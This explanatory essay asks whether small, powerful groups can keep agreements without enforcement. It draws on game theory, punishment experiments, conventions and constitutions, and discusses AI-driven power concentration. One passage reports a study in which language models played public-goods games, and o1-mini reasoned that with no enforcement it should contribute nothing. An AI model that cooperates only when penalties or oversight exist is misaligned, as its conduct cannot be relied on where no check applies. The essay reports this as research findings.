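# Aligning a group without rewards and penalties: shared commitments, commitment devices and concentrated power

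## What it means for a group to align itself, and what counts as enforcement

Members of a group often have private reasons to abandon a course they have agreed on. The usual remedy is to reward those who keep to it and penalise those who leave it. Economists, philosophers and political scientists have long asked whether people can instead be held to an agreement by common interests, promises, or advance arrangements that limit their own later choices. The question is most pressing for small groups with a great deal of power, because nobody above them can punish a breach.

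Suppose five people share control of something decisive, such as an arsenal or an AI system well ahead of any other. Any of them could use it alone, and the first to do so could dictate terms to the other four. They have all agreed not to use it alone. If no court or police force can enforce that agreement, what keeps them to it?

Each of the five may fear what the other four would do, or none of them may want sole control. They may have given their word and consider the matter settled, or they may have fitted a lock that one person cannot open. In every case, an observer would see that nobody uses the thing alone, but the agreement would fail for different reasons. Fear stops restraining a member who thinks the others can no longer retaliate, while a lock stops working when somebody copies a key.

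A group is aligned when its members reliably act on its agreed aims, even when acting otherwise would benefit them individually. That benefit is measured before counting anything the others might do in response. If their responses were counted, a group under perfect discipline could never qualify, because the discipline would have removed the temptation. The aims don't have to be good, so five conspirators who trust each other completely are well aligned. Posner and Rasmusen make a similar point in *Creating and Enforcing Norms, with Special Reference to Sanctions* about social norms, the rules that people keep up without the government's help. They note that some norms are bad and that society may gain when these are hard to enforce.

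AI researchers use "alignment" differently, to mean making a machine's goals match those of its human principal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) calls this a "vertical" problem, because one party's wishes take priority. The five have a "horizontal" problem, with several principals whose preferences all count.

### Two kinds of problem

How hard it is for the five to keep their agreement depends on what each of them wants. Two small models from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on other people's choices, help explain this. In each model, two players choose at the same time. The first number in each table cell is the payoff to the player whose choices label the rows, and the second is the other player's payoff.

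The stag hunt comes from a remark of Rousseau's about hunters who must all stay at their posts to catch a deer, while any of them could leave to catch a hare. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, gives it these payoffs:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hunt hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

A hunter who expects the other to join in does best to hunt stag, while one who expects to be alone does best to hunt hare. This is a coordination problem, in which each member wants to do its part provided the others do theirs. Neither hunter gains by abandoning a partner who hunts stag, since that would mean getting 3 instead of 4. But they may still fail to cooperate if they don't trust each other. Stag is the better choice only if the chance that the other hunter turns up is above three quarters, so a hunter who puts that chance at one half will hunt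 hare.

This gets harder as the group grows. If the hunt needs all five people, and each of the other four is independently 90 per cent likely to turn up, all four will turn up only about 66 per cent of the time, and the hare is still the better choice. Each would have to be about 93 per cent likely to turn up for joining the hunt to be better. Skyrms recounts that David Hume saw the same difficulty in the eighteenth century, when he observed that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they own in common but a thousand hardly could.

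In the prisoner's dilemma the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0:

| | Other keeps the agreement | Other breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| **Keep the agreement** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Break it** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here a player does better by breaking the agreement, whatever the other does. Breaking it earns 5 points instead of 3 if the other player keeps it, and 1 instead of 0 if the other breaks it. Yet if both break it, they get 1 point each, when they could have had 3. Trust does not help, because with these numbers a player who is sure the other will keep the agreement gains 2 points by breaking it, while one who expects the other to break it gains only 1.

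The same structure can hold for any number of people. *Social Dilemmas* (Dawes, 1980) gives the standard definition of a social dilemma, in which each member of a group gains by not doing their part, whatever the others do, but everyone loses if nobody does their part. One of its examples is a large battle, where each soldier is safer taking no risks, but if they all take none, the army gets slaughtered. Defection means abandoning the shared course of action for private gain.

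In many social dilemmas a single defector does little damage. One more car on the road during a pollution alert, another of Dawes's examples, makes no noticeable difference. Among the five, however, a single defector can do serious damage. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997) describes the philosopher Philip Pettit's distinction between ordinary free riders and "foul-dealers", whose defection leaves the others worse off than if nobody had cooperated at all. In Pettit's leading example, disarmament, if everyone lays down their weapons except one, the holdout can subjugate the rest.

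If each of the five would rather share control than hold it alone, they face a stag hunt with very high stakes, but if each would rather hold it alone, they face a prisoner's dilemma. They may well not know which game they are in, since a member who wants sole control has a strong reason to hide it.

A two-player table cannot show coalitions. Dafoe and colleagues observe that once a third player enters a game, two of the players will usually have something to gain by cooperating, if only against the third. Among the five, three might combine to shut out the other two. An agreement can therefore fail even if each member, acting alone, would keep it. It is self-enforcing when no member, and no subset able to overturn it, would gain by overturning it.

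### What counts as enforcement

Enforcement means that others reward or penalize a member for something the member has already done, and that they could have chosen not to. Much of the later argument depends on this last condition, because a penalty that someone has to choose to impose is only as dependable as that person's willingness to impose it. Seven cases show what the definition includes and excludes.

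| Case | Do others apply it after the act? | Could they decline? | Enforcement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fine | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bonus | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Expulsion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A cold shoulder | Yes | Yes, but they may not wish to | Yes, though some would object |
| A guilty conscience | No | No | Disputed; not by this definition |
| A forfeited deposit | Depends on the terms | Depends on the terms | Disputed; depends on the terms |
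| A two-key lock | No | No | No |

A fine is a clear case of enforcement. A bonus also counts, because paying people to comply influences them in the same way as charging them for a breach. *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) treats a reward as a negative sanction. Expulsion is mainly enforcement, but it is also partly prevention. The Amish, a Christian community whose rules forbid going to court, shun serious offenders, and the prospect of being shunned deters people. But expulsion also stops the expelled member from offending again inside the group, even if they don't mind leaving.

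Posner and Rasmusen distinguish two reasons for avoiding someone who has broken a norm. Some people do it as a punishment and give up something themselves, such as a pleasant dinner guest. Others do it because they take the breach as a sign that the person is unreliable, and they would rather deal with somebody else. Avoidance benefits this second group, since it saves them from a bad partner. Even if they are not punishing anybody, the definition includes them because they are responding to what the member did and could choose otherwise.

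When penalising someone is a burden, each member would rather leave it to someone else, which is the second-order free-rider problem. In Posner and Rasmusen's account, Corsican communities dealt with this by adding another layer of penalties, ostracising any man who failed to avenge an injury. People don't need such a threat to make them avoid a bad partner, because avoiding someone is less of a burden than penalising them.

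Writers do disagree about whether conscience counts as enforcement. Posner and Rasmusen list guilt as one of six kinds of sanction, along with shame and ostracism. Ayres, Bankman and Hemel (2025), in *The Law and Economics of Guilt and Shame*, agree that the prospect of guilt deters people. But they describe it as a substitute for the expense of state enforcement, which suggests that guilt is a different kind of thing.

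Posner and Rasmusen use a small model to show how guilt can keep someone honest when nobody can punish him. An employer is deciding whether to hire a young man who could steal from the firm without any risk of detection. The job pays 40, his work is worth 50 to the employer, and a theft would transfer 30 from the employer to him. He therefore gets 40 if he is honest, and 70 minus his guilt if he steals. If his guilt would be below 30, he would steal and the employer would lose 20, so the employer does not hire him. If it would be above 30, he stays honest, and the employer hires him and makes 10. He never feels the guilt, but he benefits from being someone who would feel it if he stole, provided the employer can tell.

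His parents instilled the guilt years earlier, and nobody decides at the moment of the theft whether to apply it, so a guilty conscience is not enforcement under the definition above. Another reason to leave it out depends on Dawes's distinction between external payoffs, such as money or safety, and utilities, which cover everything that moves a person, including altruism and conscience. By definition, whatever people choose has the greater utility for them. If every pang of conscience counted as a penalty, the claim that people cooperate only under threat of penalties would be nearly true by definition and would tell us very little. The payoffs in the two tables above are therefore meant as external ones.

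Shame can arise with or without enforcement. A member may feel it when nobody else knows or reacts, and it then resembles guilt. But if colleagues set out to shame a member by open criticism, that is enforcement.

A deposit counts as enforcement only if someone can decide whether a defector loses it. Suppose each of the five hands a fortune to a trustee, who may keep it if that member defects. This is enforcement because the trustee can relent. It would not be enforcement if the money were lost automatically and no one could stop it. Posner and Rasmusen's example of an automatic sanction is the driver on the wrong side of the road, who crashes without anyone having decided to punish him.

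The two-key lock is the clearest case of a constraint that works without enforcement. Lessig, in *The Constitution of Code*, points out that law and social norms work through the threat of later punishment, whereas a physical barrier works directly. A brick wall blocks people's view whether or not they fear punishment, and software can constrain them in the same way. *Architectural Regulation and the Evolution of Social Norms* similarly contrasts law, which people must ordinarily decide to enforce, with architecture, which shapes the conditions in which people act. Legal economists often use "enforcement" more broadly. Shavell (1993), in *The Optimal Structure of Law Enforcement*, counts safety regulation and injunctions among the methods of enforcement, and some of those simply prevent an act. The narrower usage is useful because it distinguishes a guard who might look away from a lock that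 somebody might pick, which fail for different reasons.

Enforcement can also be hidden in what looks like a coordination problem. Skyrms takes a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 4, 3, 2 and 1 and supposes that after every round there is a 60 per cent chance of another. Each player either always defects or plays "trigger", which means cooperating until the other player defects, then always defecting. Over the whole run, two trigger players can expect 7.5 each, a constant defector facing a trigger player can expect 7, and two constant defectors can expect 5 each. Trigger is now the best response to trigger, so the dilemma has become a stag hunt, but only because each trigger player is ready to penalise defection by withdrawing cooperation.

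### The alternatives, by name

Non-enforcement coordination is any case in which members keep to a common course without anyone ready to reward or penalise them for it. It can come from a shared commitment, which members make together and treat as a reason to act, apart from anything they would lose by breaking it. The five have a shared commitment if they keep their agreement because they gave each other their word.

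A commitment device is an arrangement made in advance that changes a member's later options or payoffs so that keeping the agreement becomes the best or only choice. The automatic deposit is an automatic-penalty device, which attaches a loss to defection without anyone later deciding to impose it. The two-key lock is an option-removing device, which makes defection impossible. A conditional commitment binds a member to act in a certain way if others do, and differently if they don't. For example, each of the five might sign away their individual access in a document that takes effect only once all five have signed. An ordinary threat differs from a conditional commitment because the person making it can still decide not to carry it out.

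### Concentrated power and the ruling group

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as an actor's ability to get the outcomes it favours, even when others resist. Power is concentrated when one actor, or a few, hold so much of it that everyone else's resistance makes little difference. In the extreme form that worries Stead and Hobbs, AI lets a few actors gain enough power to severely disempower most people, and their position becomes so entrenched that nobody can contest or reverse it.

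A ruling group is a small set of people who together hold concentrated power, with no stronger outside party to enforce agreements among them. For example, a junta that commands a country's only army is a ruling group. The board of an ordinary company is not, because a director can sue if the others cheat them. Its board would become one if the company gained control of something that let it ignore the courts.

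Members of a ruling group can still punish each other. Stead and Hobbs note that heads of state have historically had to rely on generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, any of whom might move against them. But when the members' own penalties fail, the wronged party has no outsider to turn to.

### Three readings of the question

One way to read the question "Can a group align itself without enforcement?" is as a question about whether any group could ever do so. One sound example would be enough to show that the answer is yes, but showing that it is no would take an argument covering every motive people might have for keeping an agreement.

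The question could also be whether real groups align themselves without rewards and penalties. The evidence is hard to interpret because a penalty that deters everyone is never used. A group that has punished no one for twenty years may not need punishment, or the threat of punishment may be working very well. The informative cases are those in which members could not have penalised a defector, or in which everyone knew that they would not.

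Or the question may be whether such alignment lasts among people with great power and no one above them. This is a much more demanding standard, because a single successful defection among the five may end the arrangement for good, whereas a club can survive an occasional cheat. If each of the five has a 1 per cent chance of defecting each year, independently of the others, the chance that at least one defects over twenty years is about 63 per cent.

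## How rewards and penalties hold a group together, and the argument that nothing else can

Cheating someone you will never meet again is fairly safe, but someone you have to deal with tomorrow can respond by refusing to cooperate with you. The threat of losing future cooperation is the simplest way for people to enforce an agreement without outside help.

### The threat to stop cooperating

Suppose two people repeatedly play the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Both play trigger, so a single defection ends their cooperation for good. A player tempted to defect has to weigh one good round against many bad ones, and the choice depends on how much the later rounds matter to them. Economists express this as a discount factor, δ, between 0 and 1. A payoff in the next round counts δ times as much as the same payoff now. A low δ can mean that a player is impatient or that the game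 may well end before the next round.

A player who keeps cooperating gets 3 in every round, which is worth 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, or 3/(1 − δ) in total. A player who cheats gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good as cheating if

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so δ must be at least (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or 0.5. The threat works at 0.6, where cooperating is worth 7.5 and cheating 6.5, but fails at 0.4, where cooperating is worth 5 and cheating about 5.7. A larger prize for cheating raises the threshold, which is one reason rulers can't count on this method.

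The players also mustn't know which round will be the last. If they do, both defect in that round because there is no future cooperation to withhold. Since both will defect in the last round anyway, neither can be punished for defecting in the round before, so they defect there too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Game theorists call this backward induction.

Carrying out the threat also hurts both players. After a breach, each could get 3 a round instead of 1 by starting over, and a player who expects to be forgiven has little to fear from cheating. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention this problem in *Sustaining Cooperation* as one of the weaknesses other theorists have found in such strategies.

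The folk theorem extends the result far beyond the prisoner's dilemma. If the players are patient enough and can see what everyone has done, then under some technical conditions almost any pattern of play can be an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by departing from it alone. The pattern only has to give each player more, on average, than the others could hold them down to.

That covers many patterns, some of them unpleasant. With the payoffs above, a player can always secure 1 per round by defecting. Two patient players could therefore cooperate every round and get 3 each, but they could also alternate between rounds in which both cooperate and rounds in which Ann cheats Bob. Ann would average 4 and Bob 1.5, and Bob would accept this because refusing would leave him with 1. Both players defecting forever is also an equilibrium. So the theorem shows that penalties can hold people to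 a good agreement, but gives no reason to think they will find one.

Withdrawing cooperation is clumsy in a group of more than two. In *Punish or perish?*, a review of research on punishment, the mathematician Sigmund asks whom you should reciprocate with if your group contains one cooperator and one cheat. If one of the five who share control of the arsenal defects and the others respond by abandoning the agreement, they hurt one another as well as the defector. A penalty aimed only at the defector avoids this, but somebody has to impose it.

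### Who will do the penalising?

Everyone benefits when penalties deter defectors, including people who leave the penalising to others. Sigmund describes how this second-order free-rider problem could undo cooperation in a population where everybody contributes to the common good and fines anyone who doesn't. A few people appear who contribute but never fine anybody. They do as well as their neighbours, and slightly better whenever a defector turns up, because they avoid the cost of imposing a fine. If people copy whoever does best, this type spreads until too few punishers remain to deter defection, and cooperation collapses. Punishment is also hard to establish, because a few punishers among many defectors would have to fine nearly everyone.

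Penalising people who fail to penalise only moves the problem up a level, because somebody has to do that too, and so on without end. Boyd and Richerson proposed a solution in their 1992 paper *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*. Their punishers treat a failure to punish as a breach like any other, so one rule covers every level. Once such people are common, shirkers end up worse off, and punishers seldom have to act because there are few breaches. As the words in brackets suggest, the same mechanism can hold people to any behaviour, including behaviour that harms them all. When Sigmund wrote in 2007, there was little evidence that people punish those who fail to punish. Experiments had failed to find it, although the Corsican ostracism of men who did not avenge an injury looks like a case.

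Another possibility is that people can stay out of the joint effort. In models that Sigmund reviews, when defectors take over, the effort becomes unattractive and most people leave. Cooperators and punishers then do well in the few small groups that remain, and their numbers recover. This may describe a hunting party, but it helps less when people share control of an arsenal, because anyone who walked away would be at the others' mercy.

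In the simplest version of Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, one member of a small group is a specialized enforcer and the others are producers. Each producer decides how much to contribute. Contributing leaves that producer worse off but benefits everyone else, including the enforcer. The enforcer sees who has shirked and can punish them, though doing so also hurts him. If he doesn't punish a shirker, all the producers stop contributing, and he loses his share of what they make.

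Suppose the enforcer gets 10 per round from the producers' cooperation and has a discount factor of 0.9. The rounds to come are then worth 90 to him, so he will give up as much as 90 to punish a shirker if he would otherwise lose them. If the producers also reacted to shirking by cooperating less with everyone, and this cut what he gets to 5 per round, his future rounds would be worth only 45, and he would give up no more than that to protect them. For this reason, Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that when the enforcer is effective enough, the best arrangement is a single harsh punishment, after which everybody goes back to cooperating. A weaker enforcer needs help from the community, for example through ostracism.

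The regress stops with the producers, who can discipline the enforcer simply by not contributing. Stopping is in each producer's interest once they expect the others to stop. But this works only if the enforcer needs what they produce.

An enforcer may not need even this much discipline. *The Emergence of Enforcement* (Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, 2024) describes a lawless world in which the strong can rob the weak, and shows that robbery itself can keep order. Two people start with 100 each and would have 110 each if they cooperated. The stronger one does better by taking 80 from the weaker at a cost of 40, which leaves him with 140. If there is a third person who is stronger than both, he takes 40 from each of them, leaving them with 70 each if they have cooperated. If the middle one robs the weakest instead, he becomes a richer and easier target. The strongest then takes 120 from him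 alone, leaving him with 20 at most, so the middle one does better by cooperating.

In this model, nobody is public-spirited and the game doesn't repeat, but one person must rank above everyone else. Five people of roughly equal strength have no such person, and if they did, only the cost of taking more would restrain him.

### What happens in experiments

In most of these theories, people punish only when they gain from it. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, tested whether people also punish when they don't gain from it. They put students in groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens per round, to keep or to put into a common project. Every token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members. If all four kept their tokens, they had 20 each, and if all four contributed everything, they had 32 each. But a student got back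 only 0.4 of each token they contributed, so they always earned more by keeping it.

Every student played ten rounds of this game without punishment and ten rounds with an extra stage, in which members saw what each of them had contributed and could assign one another punishment points. One point cut the target's earnings for the round by a tenth and cost the punisher 1 token, while ten points wiped out the earnings and cost 30 tokens. The "partners" stayed in the same group throughout, while the "strangers" changed groups every round. Since everyone knew when each set of ten rounds would end, backward induction implies that purely selfish players would never punish or contribute.

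The table gives the average contributions, out of 20 tokens.

| | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Strangers** | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| **Partners** | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Among the partners, 82.5 per cent contributed everything in the last round with punishment, while 53 per cent of the same people contributed nothing in the last round without it. In the sessions that began without punishment, contributions jumped in the first round that allowed it, before anybody had punished anyone, so the threat of punishment was enough to raise them.

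In the first round, however, groups with punishment earned about 40 per cent less than groups without it. Among partners, the groups with punishment had moved ahead by round four, but among strangers this took nine rounds. By the end, the advantage of punishment was roughly 20 per cent for partners and 10 per cent for strangers.

Strangers who punished had almost no chance of benefiting if the person they punished behaved better later. Fehr and Gächter think anger made these strangers punish. The two researchers asked 33 other people how they would feel about a member who gave 2 tokens when the rest had given between 14 and 18, and the average answer was 5.7 on a seven-point scale of anger and annoyance. In 2002 Fehr and Gächter published another experiment, in which no two people met twice. Sigmund recounts that contributions fell over six rounds without punishment and rose over six rounds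 with it, although average income was usually lower in the rounds with punishment.

Unlike these students, the 84 participants in a 2006 experiment by Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach could choose, in each of 30 rounds, between a group whose members could reward and punish one another and a group whose members could not. A token spent on rewarding someone gave them one token, and a token spent on punishing someone took three from them. Only 37 per cent chose the group with sanctions at first, but by the end 93 per cent were in it, and they contributed 19.3 of their 20 tokens on average.

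The second-order problem also shrank as the game went on. High contributors who punished ended up earning under 2 per cent less than those who did not, because there was hardly anyone left to punish.

Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues (2023), in *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited*, repeated the experiment with 1,008 people in seven European cities. The result held in five of them, by criteria the researchers had fixed beforehand. In Oxford only 64 per cent of participants ended up in the group with sanctions, and in Oxford and Warsaw members of that group did not earn significantly more than the others. More than half of the participants in every city chose sanctions in the first round, so the early reluctance to join did not reappear.

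Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave language models the same choice in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds. They could not talk to each other and were not told what to aim for. The table shows some of the results beside the human ones.

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Chose the group with sanctions | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
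| Humans | 18.3 | 93% (at the end) | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 58.9% | 0.50 |
| o3-mini (medium) | 11.1 | 100% | 0.71 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 0.60 |

The human contribution figure somewhat overstates how cooperative people were, since it covers only those in the group with sanctions. Still, the models clearly preferred rewards, whereas humans mostly punished. Models trained to reason at length before answering, such as o1-mini, generally cooperated less. In one written explanation, o1-mini pointed out that its group had no way to enforce cooperation and concluded that it should contribute nothing.

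Copies of GPT-4o-mini chose the group without sanctions about 40 per cent of the time but always contributed more than 5 tokens, so they cooperated to some degree even where nobody could reward or punish them. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and much more capable ones have since replaced them, so the results are weak evidence of how current systems would behave.

### The argument that enforcement is indispensable

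The collapse of cooperation in groups without punishment has encouraged a stronger claim, which is that no group can do without enforcement. Sigmund traces it back to Hobbes. In the 1960s the economist Mancur Olson argued that self-interested people will not pursue their group's interest unless someone rewards or penalises them individually, and the biologist Garrett Hardin recommended "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". Put as a series of steps, the argument is as follows:

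1. The members' interests differ in some respects.
2. So defection will sometimes benefit a member, provided nobody responds to it.
3. Loyalty, conscience and similar motives do not reliably outweigh that benefit.
4. So members will reliably keep to the agreement only if something changes what they stand to gain or lose.
5. Only other people can change this, by rewarding those who comply and penalising those who don't.
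6. Therefore no group can reliably align itself without enforcement.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo's account of powerful people fits this argument well. Members of an elite often act in step although nobody gives them orders. Ngo attributes this to a "consensus of power", the norms that are common knowledge among the elite, with the views of the most powerful counting for more. Each member follows these norms and rewards or punishes others for following or breaking them. Tolerating a breach is dangerous even for a member who doesn't care about it, because others will punish anyone who tolerates it, because they fear being punished themselves if they don't.

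This resembles Boyd and Richerson's solution to the second-order problem, since those who fail to punish become targets too. It can also sustain a norm that most of the elite dislike. Ngo suggests that in 2024 many leading Democrats privately wanted Joe Biden to give up his candidacy, but nobody wanted to say so first until his poor debate performance made it safe. They then turned on him very quickly.

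Ngo accepts that values such as morality or national identity can motivate people who expect no reward or penalty, and thinks that nearly all ideologies combine values with rewards and penalties. But he doubts that values alone could hold a society together, because a society that never coerced anyone could not deal with defectors and so would not be robust.

This argument is hard to dispute for whole societies, because any large population will include some people who don't share its values. It less clearly applies to five people who chose one another. A consensus of power also has a weakness, as the Biden case shows. It depends on what people expect others to do, and if those expectations change, the penalties can suddenly disappear or fall on the people who used to impose them.

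The argument's first and fifth steps are easy to dispute. In a stag hunt, nobody wants to defect as long as the others do their part, so there may be nothing for a penalty to correct. A two-key lock changes what a member can gain by defecting, but nobody imposes it in response to a defection. At most, the argument shows that a group with conflicting interests needs some change in its members' payoffs or options, which commitment devices could provide.

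Most of the disagreement is about the third step. Fehr and Gächter cite a survey of twelve experiments without punishment, in which people at first contributed 40 to 60 per cent of their tokens on average. By the final round, 73 per cent of the 1,042 participants contributed nothing. This is weaker evidence that good motives fail than it seems, because many of these people were probably conditional cooperators, who contribute if others do and stop when they see others taking advantage. Without punishment, they can respond to a free rider only by ceasing to contribute themselves, so a few selfish members can end cooperation in a group of mostly decent people.

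This makes the third step plausible for a mixed group, whose reliability depends on its least loyal members. A group that could pick its members well, and knew it had, might escape the problem. The laboratory groups could do neither, and their members couldn't talk to each other. In other experiments, talking makes a large difference.

Another difficulty is that enforcement often depends on the motives that the third step dismisses. The students who punished strangers in the last round gained nothing from it, and nobody would have penalised them for holding back. They acted out of anger or a sense of fairness. If such motives are too weak to rely on, then the punishments that kept contributions high were unreliable too.

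A defender of the argument can fairly reply that enforcement doesn't have to depend on anger, since the trigger player and Acemoglu and Wolitzky's enforcer both punish because it is in their interest. But this only works where people expect to go on dealing with one another, care enough about the future, and share the same expectations about who will punish what. Penalties can't easily create those shared expectations, because people need to have them before the penalties will work.

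### Where penalties fail

Even if a group needs penalties, they don't guarantee cooperation. Some people in Fehr and Gächter's experiment fined members who had contributed more than the average. The two researchers offer several explanations, including mistakes, a wish to earn more than others, and revenge by free riders who guessed who had fined them. In 2008 Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter ran a similar game in sixteen cities around the world and found that this "antisocial punishment" was rare in places such as Boston and Nottingham. In Athens and Muscat, however, people punished high contributors about as heavily as they punished free riders, and the option to punish did much less to raise cooperation.

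One way to prevent this is to restrict who may punish. In a later experiment by Fehr, antisocial punishment almost vanished when judges decided on punishment. But this again raises the question of who controls the judges, which would be a serious problem for a group with nobody above it, though it is not in a laboratory.

Retaliation is a further danger. In Fehr and Gächter's experiment, students never learned who had fined them. In another 2008 study, Nikiforakis let people strike back at those who had punished them, and they did so about a quarter of the time. Contributors became less willing to punish free riders, cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups with no punishment. The five would almost certainly know who had imposed a penalty, so their situation is closer to Nikiforakis's version of the game.

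Rewards avoid some of this trouble. Rand and colleagues reported in 2009 that in groups that stayed together, rewards kept up contributions as well as punishment did and left people better off. But the effect depends on the terms of the reward. In their game, a reward was worth more to the recipient than it cost the giver, so exchanging rewards made the group richer. In Gürerk's game, a reward only moved a token from one person to another, and it had no clear effect on later contributions, whereas punishment raised them. Rewards are also a form of enforcement, so Rand's result supports the case against punishment but doesn't show that a group can do without incentives.

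In a 2012 review of evidence from outside the laboratory, the philosopher Francesco Guala found little sign that small societies rely on individuals who make large sacrifices to punish wrongdoers. These societies still enforce their rules, but mostly through gossip, ridicule and avoidance. When they need something harsher, they tend to act together, which spreads the burden and the risk of revenge. Experiments in which individuals punish alone and at their own expense may therefore be a poor guide to how real groups keep order.

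Cofnas (2018), in *Power in Cultural Evolution and the Spread of Prosocial Norms*, objects that anyone in Gürerk's experiment could punish anyone else on the same terms, while outside the laboratory the weak usually can't punish the strong. Participants could also leave the group that had sanctions whenever they liked, while a hunter-gatherer may regard expulsion as a death sentence. And each participant had to decide alone, although real groups can discuss what to do and act on a joint plan.

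That last difference may make the experiment too pessimistic. Cofnas describes earlier work by Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, in which two groups could talk and adopt penalties before the first round. Both quickly agreed on a plan and a system of fines, and achieved about 95 per cent of the possible earnings even after paying for the fines. Cofnas also draws on the anthropologist Christopher Boehm to argue that, for much of prehistory, coalitions of the majority controlled human bands and guided their moral norms. On this view, the others' ability to combine against a strong man kept him in check. Four of the five could restrain the fifth in the same way, but only while the four together were stronger than he was.

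## Common interest and convention: coordination that needs no penalties

A rule needs no penalties if nobody wants to break it. People in the United States drive on the right, and few would move to the left if the police stopped enforcing the rule, because they would crash. Driving on the left works just as well in Britain. Americans keep to the right because each expects the others to do the same.

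### How a convention sustains itself

The philosopher David Lewis built a general theory from cases like this one in 1969. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) explains, he called a regular way of behaving in some recurring situation a convention if five things are true of a group and are common knowledge in it:

1. Everyone conforms.
2. Everyone expects the others to conform.
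3. Everyone has roughly the same preferences about what the group might do.
4. If all but one person conform, everyone wants that last person to conform too.
5. There is some other, incompatible way of behaving that everyone would feel the same about if the rest of the group followed it.

The fourth condition makes penalties unnecessary because, when all the others conform, everyone wants the last person to conform too, including that person. The condition fails in the prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by breaking the agreement even if the other keeps it.

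Lewis expected people to reproach or distrust anyone who broke a convention, since the breach would go against that person's own preferences as well as everyone else's. The philosopher Margaret Gilbert replied that conventions only tend to attract sanctions, and that rational people could in principle follow one without treating it as a norm or trying to enforce it. She meant this as an objection, because she thinks a real convention tells people what they ought to do. But if she is right about what rational people could do, a group can keep to a common course of action without enforcement, at least where its members' interests coincide.

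People still have to arrive at a convention. The economist Thomas Schelling, whose book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) inspired Lewis, found that they can often do this without talking. He asked students when and where they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate beforehand. Any time and place would do if both people chose it, yet the most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Such an answer is a focal point, which means it stands out and each person can expect the other to notice that. Equal shares might be a focal point for the five people who share control of an arsenal, but they might not be if one person built the arsenal and the other four paid for it.

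People can also coordinate when they prefer different outcomes, as long as they care more about acting together. Suppose Ann and Bob want to have dinner together but have different favourite restaurants. Each gets 2 points if they meet at their own favourite, 1 if they meet at the other's, and 0 if they fail to meet. In one equilibrium, each independently picks their own favourite two times in three. They often miss each other, and each averages two thirds of a point. If they both follow the same coin toss instead, they always meet and each averages 1.5 points. Neither gains by ignoring the coin, since that would mean eating alone.

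### How much trust the stag hunt takes

An agreement to share power is usually riskier than a convention like driving on the right. As in the stag hunt, someone who does their part can end up with nothing if the others don't do theirs. With Skyrms's payoffs, hunting stag is the better choice only if the chance that the others join is above 0.75. If the hunt needs all five people and each of the other four has reliability *r*, that chance is *r*⁴, which is why each had to be about 93 per cent reliable.

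Much of the difficulty comes from needing everyone. If any four of the five could catch the stag, a hunter would need only three of the other four to turn up, and each would need to be only about 76 per cent reliable. An agreement to leave an arsenal alone also needs everyone if one person's breach can ruin it.

The hunters' choices also depend on one another, because each hunter is trying to guess what the others will do. Suppose all five would be happy to share control and each knows this about the other four. One member might still worry that a second doubts a third and will seize control to be safe. That worry could be enough to make the first member seize control instead.

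They lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* contrasts this with mutual knowledge, in which each person knows the fact but may not know that the others do. Its example is a class in which every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late. If one of them says so aloud, nobody learns anything new about the instructor, but they all learn that the others know. An open declaration by the five could help in the same way, even if it only repeated what each of them already believed.

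Ken Binmore and Richard Moore have criticised Lewis for requiring common knowledge. The hunter in the example above doesn't need it, only more than 75 per cent confidence that the others will come. But he also needs to be right about them. Four people who mistakenly trust the fifth are in more danger than four who have doubts, and a member who secretly wanted sole control would happily join the declaration.

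### Constitutions without an enforcer

Constitutions are a good test of what conventions can achieve, because they bind the people who would normally enforce the rules. In *Social Yes; Contract No* (2014), the political theorist Russell Hardin argues that a constitution should not be thought of as a contract. A third party, usually the state, enforces contracts, but no outsider enforces a constitution. People mostly acquiesce in one because this serves them better than trying to change it, and because it is hard for a whole society to move to new rules together. Anyone who goes against the established conventions tends to end up worse off more or less automatically, without others having to act.

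For example, if a president loses an election and keeps issuing orders, the civil service may ignore them. Officials may do this without meaning to punish him, simply because they expect everyone else to take orders from his successor and see no point in doing otherwise.

The economist Peter Leeson is less optimistic. He argues in *Government Clubs and Constitutions* (2011) that private clubs have self-enforcing constitutions because somebody profits when a club keeps its rules, clubs compete with one another, and people can choose a club that suits them. Governments lack these features, and the five would too, since a member who left in protest would still have to live under whatever the other four decided.

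Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast (2012) estimate that half of the democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 failed within about sixteen years. If the risk were constant, about 4 per cent of the surviving constitutions would fail each year.

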